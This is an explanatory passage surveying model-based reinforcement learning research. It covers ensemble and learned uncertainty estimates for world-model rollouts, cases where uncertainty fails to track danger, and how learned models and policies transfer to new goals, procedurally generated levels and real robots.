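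In experiments by Lutter and colleagues, using an ensemble of networks that each output a single next state doubled the reward on one task, catching a ball in a cup. On the other tasks it raised the reward by at most 20%, which made little visible difference to the behaviour. With networks that output a bell curve over next states, an ensemble helped significantly on every task except cart-pole. Using more than five networks added little, and a single network never failed completely on a task where an ensemble succeeded. The computation needed for training and planning grows in proportion to the number of networks, and Lutter and colleagues did not test whether one network given the same total computation would do as well.

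They also found that plain networks could get some of the benefit by learning to predict three to five steps ahead, using their own earlier predictions as inputs. Plain ensembles trained this way did as well as bell-curve ensembles or better, although bell-curve ensembles did better when both kinds learned to predict one step at a time, as in PETS.

Every model failed on the fifth task, making a humanoid stand. The planner found actions that let the simulated humanoid float in midair. Even in the ball task, it sometimes found a way to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The networks predicted collisions with the cup correctly for ordinary action sequences, but the search found one where their predictions were wrong. This ensemble averaged rewards, as PETS does, so its failure is only weak evidence about methods that explicitly avoid disagreement. But it shows that several networks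 aren't enough to prevent model exploitation.

Other methods produce several predictions with less computation. If dropout stays on after training, each run of the same network gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of those answers estimates its uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights, and drawing several sets of weights gives several predictions. Calculating that distribution exactly takes a great deal of computation for large networks, so engineers approximate it. Chua and colleagues preferred ensembles because they are simple and add no settings to tune. On cart-pole, PETS needed around 2,000 steps of data, about as much as an earlier Bayesian network.

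Dropout takes less time to train than several networks but can be slower to use. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) measured computation time per episode on a navigation task: 1.0 second for planning without an uncertainty estimate, 1.4 seconds with three networks, and 4.2 seconds with 20 dropout passes.

### Stopping rollouts where the networks disagree

MBPO uses the same rollout length for all starting states, although some are in well-explored regions and others are at the edge of those regions. MACURA, the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, measures the disagreement between the networks at every simulated step and ends the rollout when it exceeds a threshold.

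MACURA compares the networks' whole bell curves, pair by pair, and averages the results. For two curves with the same variance *v* and means a distance *d* apart, its measure works out to

$$D=\frac{d^2}{8v}$$

A difference of 0.1 gives D = 0.125 if both networks predict a standard deviation of 0.1, and D = 12.5 if they predict 0.01. Errors in the predicted variances therefore make the measure less reliable. Variances that are too small stop rollouts early, which wastes simulated data but is fairly safe. Variances that become very large in unfamiliar states would make a large difference look negligible, which is one more reason to clamp them.

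The supporting theorem limits how much a policy's return in these rollouts can exceed its real return. The limit depends on the model's worst one-step error inside the trusted region and on how long the rollout stays there. To turn this into an algorithm, the researchers assume that each network is flexible enough to represent the true dynamics. If so, agreement among the networks suggests that they have learned those dynamics. But a single bell curve can't represent a foot that may or may not hit the ground, and networks that share this limitation may all make the same wrong prediction. On a simulated pendulum with known physics, disagreement was high in roughly the same regions as the model's true error. On the standard simulated robots, MACURA learned from less data and reached higher returns than earlier MBPO-type methods.

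Small errors can still add up while a rollout stays inside the trusted region. Infoprop, a 2025 method from the same group, tracks this accumulation. It also corrects for the extra variance that comes from picking a random network at each step. Suppose the system's true randomness has a variance of 1 per step, and the variance between the networks' means is also 1. The simulated variance is then 2 per step. After 100 steps of a random walk, it is 200 instead of 100, so the standard deviation of the simulated states is about 41% too large.

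Infoprop averages the networks' predictions, giving more weight to those with lower variance, and treats the remaining differences as noise on a communication channel. In one dimension, if the fused prediction has variance *v* and the networks' means vary around it with variance *d*, the uncertainty about the corresponding real state is

$$\frac{v\,d}{v+d}$$

The uncertainty estimated from the networks' disagreement is zero when they agree perfectly. At each step, Infoprop converts this uncertainty into an amount of lost information and adds it to a running total. The rollout ends when either the disagreement at one step or the running total becomes too large.

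In their 2026 overview of this work, Frauenknecht and colleagues report that Infoprop supports much longer rollouts than earlier methods. They also used it on a real robot, a small unicycle that falls over unless its motors react very quickly. After 11 minutes of real-world data, the learned policy raced the robot much better than a conventional controller that plans with engineers' equations. This is strong evidence that the whole system works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the disagreement checks, because the comparison didn't include the same agent without them.

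In simulation, the group also trained a filter that changes an agent's action when the model predicts that the action would lead to a failure or into an uncertain region. The filter reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, but it does not strictly guarantee safety.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

These methods mostly use models whose inputs are positions and speeds. An agent that sees only images usually has a latent dynamics model. In Dreamer, an encoder compresses each image, together with a memory of earlier ones, into a latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement still reveals errors there:

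1. They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task and a million steps per run. For each run, they also trained five networks to predict the next latent state, and measured their disagreement as MACURA does.
2. They picked ten familiar starting states per run, where disagreement was lowest, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it was highest.
3. From each state, they ran the trained policy in the latent model ten times for 50 steps without any new images. In a second set of rollouts, a new image corrected the latent state at every step.
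4. An added network translated each latent state into the positions of the robot's body parts. The researchers compared these with the true positions, which they got by replaying the same actions in the simulator.

Without new images, the error grew from both types of starting state, but the disagreement between networks did not. Disagreement stayed low from familiar states. From unfamiliar states, it started high and quickly fell to the same low level, even as the predicted body moved further from the true one.

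Berger and colleagues think the latent model pulls rollouts towards regions with plenty of training data. When they plotted the latent states in two dimensions, a rollout from an unfamiliar state soon joined the main paths of familiar movement. A comparable rollout from an ordinary ensemble on the half-cheetah became unstable, and disagreement between its networks stayed high. They describe these plots as observations, not proof of the mechanism.

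Suppose the real cheetah has fallen, but the model predicts that it recovered and ran on. All five networks were trained on many examples of running, so they agree about the next step. Their predictions may be correct for a running cheetah, but the real one has fallen. Disagreement at one step measures whether that transition is familiar, so it can't detect an earlier error.

A trained agent tends to do well in the states it is familiar with. The model predicted rewards accurately when it received new images, but in rollouts without them it consistently predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

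Disagreement probably fell partly because the researchers chose the starting states with the most extreme values, which tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This can't explain why the error grew from familiar states while disagreement stayed flat. The translated positions were also imperfect, but a fixed translation error would not by itself widen the gap during a rollout.

It is less clear how much harm the effect does, because Berger and colleagues did not measure how it affects learning. Dreamer agents learn well on many tasks, and DreamerV3 usually trains on 15-step rollouts, which leave less time for errors to grow than the 50 steps in this test. The experiments used Dreamer's older and newer types of latent state but left out DreamerV3's other changes.

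### When uncertainty measures something other than danger

Wang's study shows a different failure. A simulated robot has to cross a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It detects them with lidar, which measures distances in 32 directions. The planner compares 50 sequences of ten actions and minimises

$$\text{distance to the goal}+\lambda\times\text{risk}$$

plus a small cost for large actions. Wang kept the model and planner the same and tried four measures of risk, each on the same 200 episodes:

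| Weight on risk (λ) | Disagreement | Network trained on past collisions | Distance to nearest obstacle | Time until a close approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% collisions | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

Penalising uncertainty raised collisions from 26% to 34%, while the other signals cut them to between 1% and 14%. Wang explains that an obstacle is fairly predictable once the lidar has detected it, so the networks agree about what happens near it. They disagree more in open areas with little data. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore move from open ground into a narrow gap between obstacles.

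The measurements suggest that uncertainty and safety are almost unrelated, although Wang describes them as "anti-correlated". Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.11 overall, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones.

The increase in collisions, from 52 to 68, is also uncertain. A simple test that treats the two sets of episodes as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08. A paired test might be more sensitive because the episodes were identical, but the one Wang reports compares disagreement with the collision network, not with the planner without a penalty. The 26% baseline collision rate also doesn't match any of the four models in the study's main comparison, which had rates of 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%. The evidence that disagreement failed to reduce collisions is much stronger than the evidence that it increased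 them.

The comparison favours the other signals, because at λ = 0 the planner's cost has no term for collisions. Distance to the nearest obstacle supplies that missing information, and the planner calculates it from the obstacles' measured positions. The collision network had about 50,000 labelled examples. Disagreement does not show which outcomes are bad, so it is unlikely to replace a penalty for crashing.

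More data did not solve the problem either. Increasing one model's training set from 25 to 400 episodes cut its prediction error by a factor of 3.4 but only lowered its collision rate from 16% to 14%. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the agent can't observe everything and a small change in its path can cause a crash. In smoother, fully observed tasks, uncertainty penalties work more as intended.

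The failures in Wang's arena and in Dreamer need different remedies. In the Dreamer experiments, the estimate failed to detect the model's error, so a better estimate would help. In the arena, even a perfect estimate of model error would not make the planner avoid a wall that the model predicts accurately. An agent needs a separate definition of danger, which it can combine with uncertainty. The filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues combines the two by avoiding both predicted failures and uncertain regions.

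### Learning doubt from experience

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) proposes replacing disagreement with an estimate of how much experience supports each transition. The method, LucidWM, applies to models whose latent state consists of categorical variables, each with *K* possible values. DreamerV3, for example, has 32 such variables, with *K* = 32.

An ordinary model turns its *K* output scores into probabilities. LucidWM instead treats them as amounts of evidence, e₁ to e_K, with a total of *S*. It then calculates a doubt *u* and the probability of each value:

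$$u=\frac{W}{W+S},\qquad p_i=(1-u)\frac{e_i}{S}+\frac{u}{K}$$

*W* is a constant, usually 2. With evidence of 6, 2 and 0 for three values, the total is 8, the doubt is 0.2 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. DreamerV3 always mixes in 1% uniform probability. By this formula, that corresponds to 198 units of evidence for every transition, including those it has never seen.

The usual training loss can't determine the total amount of evidence, because different amounts can give identical probabilities. Wen and colleagues add a term that pulls all evidence towards zero, so evidence should remain only where the data supports it. If a model stored each state-action pair separately, the uncertainty after *N* visits to a pair would ideally be 2/(2 + *N*). The theory doesn't guarantee this for a neural network, which uses the same weights for many states, so support for the method has to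 come from experiments.

Doubt carries over from one simulated step to the next. Each step has a trust τ, which is (1 − u)/(1 − 0.01), and LucidWM multiplies these along the rollout. If two steps have a doubt of 0.4 and the rest have the minimum of 0.01, trust falls to 0.61 and then 0.37. It stays at 0.37 even if the rollout returns to familiar states, where one-step disagreement would fall back to normal. The training target then becomes

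$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\big(w\,R_{t+1}+(1-w)\,V(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad w=\lambda\,\tau_{t+1}$$

Here *V* is the critic's estimate, *w* is the weight on the rest of the rollout, and λ is a constant, usually 0.95. Where trust is low, the rollout continues, but the critic's estimate replaces more of the simulated future.

Wen and colleagues compared doubt with 17 other measures on four world models. In one test, they opened a sealed room in a maze after training. Its walls looked familiar but its layout was new. The scores below give the chance that a measure is higher for a frame from the new room than for a familiar one, so 0.5 is a coin toss:

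| World model | LucidWM's doubt | Disagreement between five networks | Best of the other measures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

With DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, disagreement was usually lower in the new room than in the familiar maze. This supports the concern about latent models, although disagreement worked well with EMERALD.

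Another test replaced the actions in simulated rollouts with random ones and divided each uncertainty measure's new value by its old one. LucidWM's measure rose most in every case, by 15% to 462%. Dropout's ratios were erratic, ranging from 0.05 to 4.37. But these ratios depend on each measure's starting value. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a ratio of 2, while a rise from 1.1 to 1.2 gives only 1.09, even if both measures separate good rollouts from bad ones equally well.

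Tests against actual prediction error are more informative. Wen and colleagues ranked simulated steps by trust, dropped the worst fifth, and measured how much the average error fell. Dropping the latest steps worked about as well, because later steps have larger errors. When they compared only steps at the same depth, ranking by trust still removed 11% of the error, averaged over ten runs, compared with 3.6% for ranking by how spread out the prediction was. Trust therefore adds some information beyond the length of the rollout, but this comparison did not include disagreement between networks. Doubt is also a poor guide to the size of an error. During one training run, the one-step error fell about 25-fold while doubt only halved.

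### Does acting on doubt help?

In one maze experiment, researchers repainted part of a dead end. An agent that turned around after three doubtful frames reached its goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without this rule took 362. This is a single pair of runs, and the location of the paint favored the rule, because turning back is the right choice in a dead end. As in Wang's arena, an unfamiliar area is not necessarily a bad one. If the repainted area had been on the way to the goal, the same rule could have slowed the agent down, even though the paint did not affect where it could walk.

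Broader evidence comes from Crafter, a survival game with caves and lava. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, an agent that weighted simulated futures by trust died 3.80 times per 1,000 steps instead of 4.08, an improvement of about 7% (p = 0.041). LucidWM also scored 15.6% on the game's standard measure, against 9.0% for the unmodified DreamerV3. The error bars for those scores reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs, so they don't show how reliably the advantage would recur.

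None of this directly addresses the problem in *Biased Dreams*. Wen and colleagues did show that doubt rises when rollouts leave familiar states. They ran 48 rollouts from familiar states with random actions, and about nine in ten had unusually high doubt by the fortieth step. Those rollouts moved far from the training data and stayed there, whereas Berger and colleagues' rollouts followed a trained policy and drifted back toward the data. Multiplied trust should help when a rollout starts in an unfamiliar state, because the early doubt would persist. When a rollout starts in a familiar state, LucidWM would need to detect the small errors that ensemble disagreement missed.

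It might not correct the overestimated rewards either. Wen and colleagues prove that a critic trained on their target converges to the policy's value in the learned model, as it does with the ordinary target. Trust changes how quickly the critic converges. If the model is too optimistic, a critic that learns only from its rollouts will eventually be too optimistic as well, although lower trust may limit the error earlier in training.

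Repeating Berger and colleagues' experiment with LucidWM would test both points. Researchers would start from familiar states, follow the trained policy for 50 steps without new images, and check whether disagreement between the networks rises as the predicted body moves away from the real one. They could also compare the predicted rewards with the rewards the same actions earn in the simulator.

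## Does a model learned from limited data carry over to new conditions?

An agent often has to work in conditions other than those that produced its data. A warehouse robot may get a new item to fetch, move to a building with a different floor plan, or run on motors that respond differently from the ones in its simulator. Researchers call it transfer when something an agent learned in one set of conditions helps it in another. What counts as limited data depends on which condition changes:

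| What changes | Example | What stays the same | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The half-cheetah has to run backwards | The dynamics | Transitions, and how many different states and actions they cover |
| The scene or level | The walls of a maze move | The rules of movement and the type of goal | Levels |
| The dynamics | A policy moves from a simulator to a robot | The goal | Environments with different physics |

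A large number of transitions can hide a small number of levels. Suppose an agent has to learn the average of some quantity that varies between levels with a standard deviation of 1, and each step measures it with a noise of 10. If the agent spreads *N* steps evenly over *L* levels, the variance of its error is

$$\frac{1}{L}+\frac{100}{N}$$

With a million steps in one level, the variance is 1.0001. Spreading the same steps over 100 levels reduces it to 0.0101, which makes the typical error about ten times smaller. More steps in the single level would reduce only the second term, which is already negligible.

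### A new goal in the same world

A dynamics model predicts the next state without using the reward. If a simulated cheetah trained to run forwards has to run backwards, its critic and policy are out of date, but the physics is the same. A planner can keep the old model and score action sequences with the new reward.

In *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) reused a learned model for new tasks with a simulated robot hand. They trained three networks on 100,000 transitions, or 2.7 hours of data, from the hand learning to rotate two balls counter-clockwise in its palm. Without further training, the hand could use the same networks to rotate the balls clockwise, move a single ball to a chosen place or hold a chosen pose. The researchers show these behaviours on video but do not report success rates.

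Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested a larger change of goal. Their agent is a dot that moves through two rooms joined by a door. They trained a latent dynamics model, PLDM, on logs without rewards, and used it to plan actions that bring the dot close to a goal. Then they reversed the sign of the distance in the planner's objective, so that the dot had to keep away from a pursuer. HILP, a model-free method, had reached goals in 100% of tests, compared with 79.6% for PLDM, but PLDM was better at evading the pursuer.

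A model learned earlier helps in new conditions only where it is accurate, and that depends on the policies that collected its data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this dependence for MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned latent model. MuZero's model predicts rewards and values, so it depends more on the agent's goal than an ordinary dynamics model does, but the same measurement would work for either.

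He and colleagues trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions from states the agents visited, and compared the predicted rewards with the true ones. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. On the cart and spacecraft tasks, early models also made large errors when used to evaluate the better policies the same agents learned later.

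These errors limited planning. MuZero normally uses its policy network to guide which actions the search explores. When He et al. gave every action equal weight instead and estimated later rewards with random rollouts in the model, planning failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. A new goal creates a similar problem because the old policy no longer guides the search well, and the planner has to consider actions for which the model has little data.

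Sobal and colleagues show how much coverage matters when the number of transitions stays the same. Normally, about 35% of their recorded trajectories went through the door. In another dataset, also of 3 million transitions, none did, but the tests still required the dot to reach the other room:

| Method | Success with normal data | Success with no trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM, which plans with a dynamics model | 79.6% | 34.4% |
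| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL, the best of four methods that train a policy to reach given goals | 96.4% | 26.3% |

PLDM had plenty of data on both rooms but had to extrapolate the one movement that every test required. HILP's performance did not drop. It learns a representation in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them, along with a policy for moving in any direction in that representation. Sobal and colleagues think this makes it easy to connect trajectories from different rooms. An agent can therefore reuse things other than a dynamics model for a new goal, and a dynamics model is not always the most robust option.

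A new goal also requires new data if nobody can write down its reward. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot (2026) considers agents that train on reward-free data so that they can later pursue any reward. If the reward comes from a user's feedback, such an agent still has to act and see how the user responds. Bagot's method generates exploratory policies from the pretrained agent and favours those that reduce uncertainty about the reward.

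### New levels of the same game

The most common benchmarks of the 2010s tested agents in the environments they had trained in, so a high score could come from a general skill or from memorising a level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to tell the two apart. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many as they like.

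They trained agents on different numbers of levels, always for 256 million steps, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two types of network, a small one with three layers and a deeper one called IMPALA:

| Training levels | Steps per level | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels | Small network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
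| 100 | 2,560,000 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 512,000 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 256,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 64,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited (about 2 million) | About 130 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

The agents trained on 100 levels had over 2.5 million steps in each level but still failed on a third of new ones. Those trained on 16,000 levels had 160 times less practice per level, yet the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The choice of network made no difference with only 100 levels, but the deeper one generalised much better with 500 or more, so here too a smaller network is a poor remedy for overfitting.

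The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the game. In a second game, the agent had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the cells around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. The difference disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried standard treatments for overfitting on 500 CoinRun levels. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation (which rescales the network's internal signals) and covering random parts of the image all improved results on new levels. Combining several helped only slightly more, which suggests that they address similar causes. But when Nikishin and colleagues reused data heavily, weight decay and dropout lowered SAC's score. This difference fits the view that the CoinRun agents were memorising and that SAC's main problem was something else.

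Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each game. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, a larger set also improved scores on the training levels, which rarely happens in supervised learning. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum.

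The researchers also imitated Atari games by training agents on the same levels in the same order every time. The agents mastered the first several levels in most games. When the researchers then chose the levels at random, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. A high score on Atari 100k is therefore evidence that an agent learns a particular game quickly, but only weak evidence that it could play new levels.

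### Where these benchmarks stand now

Researchers still use Procgen in 2026, usually training on 200 easy levels or 500 hard ones. Chen and colleagues use the easy setting. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the hard setting, penalises complicated functions in the policy network, and reports better generalisation in all four games it tested.

Papers often report the difference between training and test scores but fail to compare either score with random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, made that comparison for eight games with 200 training levels. In the game heist, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.88 on new levels, while random actions scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, well above the 3.54 of random play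 there, but did not improve the score on new levels. These were standard agents with a small budget, so the result is weak evidence about the best current methods, but it shows that all the apparent progress in a game can come from overfitting to its training levels.

World models can also fail on new levels. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024), standard models trained on 500 CoinRun levels could not reconstruct enemies that first appeared in harder levels, although the paper's own method could. A world-model dataset with many transitions can still cover few levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses a million transitions per Procgen game, but they come from only 200 levels.

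Planning may reduce the number of levels an agent needs. Sobal and colleagues collected one million random transitions from 5, 10, 20 or 40 small mazes, keeping the amount of data the same each time. Their planning method, PLDM, reached goals in new mazes even after training in only five, while the other five methods failed. All six methods solved at least 97% of tests when they trained and tested in a single maze.

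A likely reason is that the rule for movement is local, since a wall stops the agent wherever the wall is. A planner can combine this rule with a picture of a new maze to find a route, whereas a policy has to learn to read the right direction from the whole picture. PLDM's architecture may also have helped, because its prediction network processes the picture in small neighbouring patches, which suits a local rule. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of planning.

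### Why an agent with few training levels should hedge

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that having too few training levels changes which policy is best, as well as how accurately the agent can learn it. In their main example, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to guess which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and has to guess again about the same picture, up to 20 times.

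Each picture determines its label, so the best policy on the training pictures is always to give the correct label. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures learned such a policy. On a new picture, it either guesses correctly at once or repeats the same wrong guess until the episode ends, because its guess depends only on the picture, which doesn't change.

Suppose the training data leaves four labels possible for a new picture, with probabilities of 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%. With the limit of 20 guesses, five policies would then make the following numbers of wrong guesses on average:

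| Policy | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 7.2 |
| Guess at random, with equal chances | 3.0 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the probabilities | 2.5 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities | 2.2 |
| Try the labels in order, from most to least likely | 0.6 |

Repeating the most likely label fails 36% of the time and then costs 20 points, which gives 7.2. Trying the labels in order is the best policy, but it requires a memory of earlier guesses. Without the 20-guess limit, a policy that has no memory and picks label *y* with probability π(y) makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average when *y* is correct. Its overall average is

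$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}-1$$

where p(y) is the probability that *y* is correct. This is lowest when π(y) is proportional to √p(y), which in the example means guessing the four labels 44%, 22%, 22% and 11% of the time.

On a training picture, one label has a probability of 100%, so trying labels from most to least likely works no better than repeating the most likely one. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to learn to try other labels in case its first guess is wrong. In the experiment, DQN performed as well in training as a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that tried labels from most to least likely, but it did worse than both on new pictures.

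The same argument applies to levels of a game. Many possible worlds are consistent with the levels an agent has seen, and it can't observe which of them it is in. A task that shows the agent everything about its current state therefore becomes partially observed. If *D* is the training data and *M* is a possible world, a policy's expected return on new levels is its average over those worlds:

$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

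This holds if the agent starts from the right probabilities for the different worlds. The policy with the highest average reward across worlds may not be the best in any single world. Suppose a red button gives a reward of 1 in world A and −2 in world B, a blue button does the reverse, and a grey button always gives 0. If the two worlds are equally likely, pressing red or blue gives an average reward of −0.5. An agent without memory should therefore always press grey, although grey is not the best button in either world. An agent with memory can press red once, see from the reward which world it is in, and then press the best button for that world.

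Ghosh and colleagues turned the argument into a method called LEEP. It trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels, penalises disagreement between them, and keeps every action to which at least one of them assigns a high probability. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than a standard agent in three Procgen games and equally well in a fourth. With only 50 maze levels, the standard agent's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of an untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also helped, but less.

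Other experiments also support hedging. In CoinRun, making the agents act more randomly during training improved generalisation more than any of the standard methods for reducing overfitting. Keshari found that sampling actions from a policy's probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels of the game miner, while always taking the most likely action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 from random play. A policy that always makes the same choice may keep repeating a failed route, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. In another game, fruitbot, always taking the most likely action scored higher than sampling, at 25.8 against 22.9. Ghosh and colleagues would expect such differences, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is.

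### From a simulator to a robot

A policy that trains in one simulator adapts to its exact physical constants, and it can also exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a robot arm is a distance *s* from its target, and an action *a* moves it by *ba*, where *b* is the strength of the motor:

$$s'=s+ba$$

In the simulator, b is 1, so the best policy is a = −s, which reaches the target in one step. If the real motor has b = 2.2, the same policy gives s′ = −1.2s. The arm overshoots the target by more with each step, and after ten steps it is about six times as far away as when it started. Training for millions more steps in the simulator would not help, because b is always 1 there.

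Domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, which differ in properties such as friction or surface textures. In the example, engineers could vary *b* between 0.5 and 2.5 and look for a policy a = −ks that works throughout that range. At each step, the policy leaves a share |1 − bk| of the distance. The worst case within the range is smallest at k = 2/3:

| Motor strength (*b*) | Share of distance left by the policy for *b* = 1 | Share left by the randomised policy |
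|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.33 |

The randomised policy is slower in the original simulator but works on the real motor. It fails at b = 3.5, which is outside its training range. Engineers therefore have to guess how the real robot might differ from the simulator, and training on a wider range usually makes the policy more cautious.

Online adaptation avoids some of this loss of performance by estimating the dynamics while the agent acts. If the arm starts at s = 1, the randomised policy chooses a = −0.67. If the arm ends up at −0.47, it has moved by −1.47, so the agent can calculate that *b* is −1.47/−0.67, or 2.2. Its next action can then be −s/b, which reaches the target exactly. A real robot has many unknown properties and noisy sensors, so estimating its dynamics would take more than one step.

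As in the guessing game, adaptation requires memory, because the agent can't observe the motor's strength directly and can only infer it from earlier steps. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, have improved generalisation in projects such as a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube.

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) measures how much an agent gains from taking changes in both the reward and the dynamics into account. It builds on successor features, which are predictions of how much of each reward-related feature a policy will collect in the future. Multiplying these totals by the weights of a new reward gives the new values without further training. But the totals also depend on the dynamics, so the paper's method, RSF, models variation in the dynamics too. The researchers tested four versions on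 new combinations of reward and dynamics:

| Method | Average error in predicted values | Agreement with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| RSF | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| USFA, which uses the same training data but does not separate reward from dynamics | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| RSF with variation in the reward only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| RSF with variation in the dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The version that varied only the dynamics had the largest value errors but the second-best policy, because a policy only has to rank actions correctly. Its training environments had just two settings of the dynamics. But the researchers gave every agent the true parameters of the new reward and dynamics during the tests. A robot would have to estimate these parameters from experience, and errors in those estimates would make the results worse.

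Few experiments keep changing both goals and dynamics over a long period. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that methods that learn without rewards and add a reward later usually keep the dynamics fixed, so their results do not show what happens when both keep changing.

If only the dynamics change, the agent may be able to keep part of what it learned. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) keeps the encoder and retrains only the dynamics model. This assumes that the encoder's features contain everything the new dynamics depend on. An encoder trained only on floors with the same grip, for example, might ignore the visual signs of ice.

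Engineers can also avoid the gap between simulator and robot by learning the dynamics on the robot itself. Nagabandi and colleagues did this with a real five-fingered hand and two balls. A second robot arm picked up dropped balls and put them back, so practice could continue without a person. After less than two hours, the hand could turn the balls 90 degrees in about 100% of attempts. With up to four hours of data, it could turn them 180 degrees in about 54%. By comparison, Sobal and colleagues note that OpenAI trained a robot hand in 2018 on the equivalent of 100 years of experience, though the task was different.

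This project's dynamics model learned only from real data, but the camera system that located the balls trained in a simulator first and then on real images. The researchers labelled only about 100 of the real images by hand, and software used them to label over 10,000. The dynamics data came from one hand with one pair of balls, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would work on another hand.

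### Pretrained world models

Developers hope that pretraining a world model on a large, varied dataset will reduce the data needed in each new setting. Zidan and colleagues cite Meta's V-JEPA 2, Google DeepMind's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos as evidence that large-scale pretraining can produce useful simulators, including for robot planning. They also list the move from simulation to reality and compounding errors as persistent problems. A simulator's usefulness doesn't by itself show how much data pretraining saves. Measuring that requires comparing agents with and without pretraining, given the same amount of data from the new setting.

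Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on a smaller scale in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*. Their agents received no task rewards during pretraining. Instead, one network learned to predict the output of another with fixed random weights, and the agents earned a reward where the prediction was poor. The prediction improves on familiar observations, so this reward encourages the agents to look for new ones. The agents then learned specific tasks from ordinary rewards.

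Researchers compared a version of MuZero with a model-free agent of similar design and swapped components between the two. Agents that used a dynamics model both during and after pretraining transferred best. Their advantage came partly from the pretrained dynamics model and partly from the pretrained policy.

Model-based agents had a larger advantage when pretraining and the later tasks used the same environment. In Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the arm stayed the same but the later tasks involved some new objects. Pretraining also used a great deal of experience. In the survival game Crafter, the agents explored for 150 million steps before learning the tasks in 1 million. This is worthwhile if rewards are hard to obtain and exploration is easy, as in a simulator, but not if every step wears out a robot.

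In experiments by Sobal and colleagues, PLDM reached its goals almost half the time with only a few thousand transitions, beating the model-free methods. When good data was plentiful, the model-free methods did better. PLDM was also slow because it searched for a plan as it went, taking 13.4 seconds for a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for a model-free policy. All these tests used simple navigation tasks, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the results would hold for physical robots.

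Pretraining on ordinary video raises another difficulty because most videos don't record the actions that caused what they show. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model could treat the missing actions as hidden variables and infer them from the changes between frames. A robot would still need some data of its own to learn which motor commands produce those changes.

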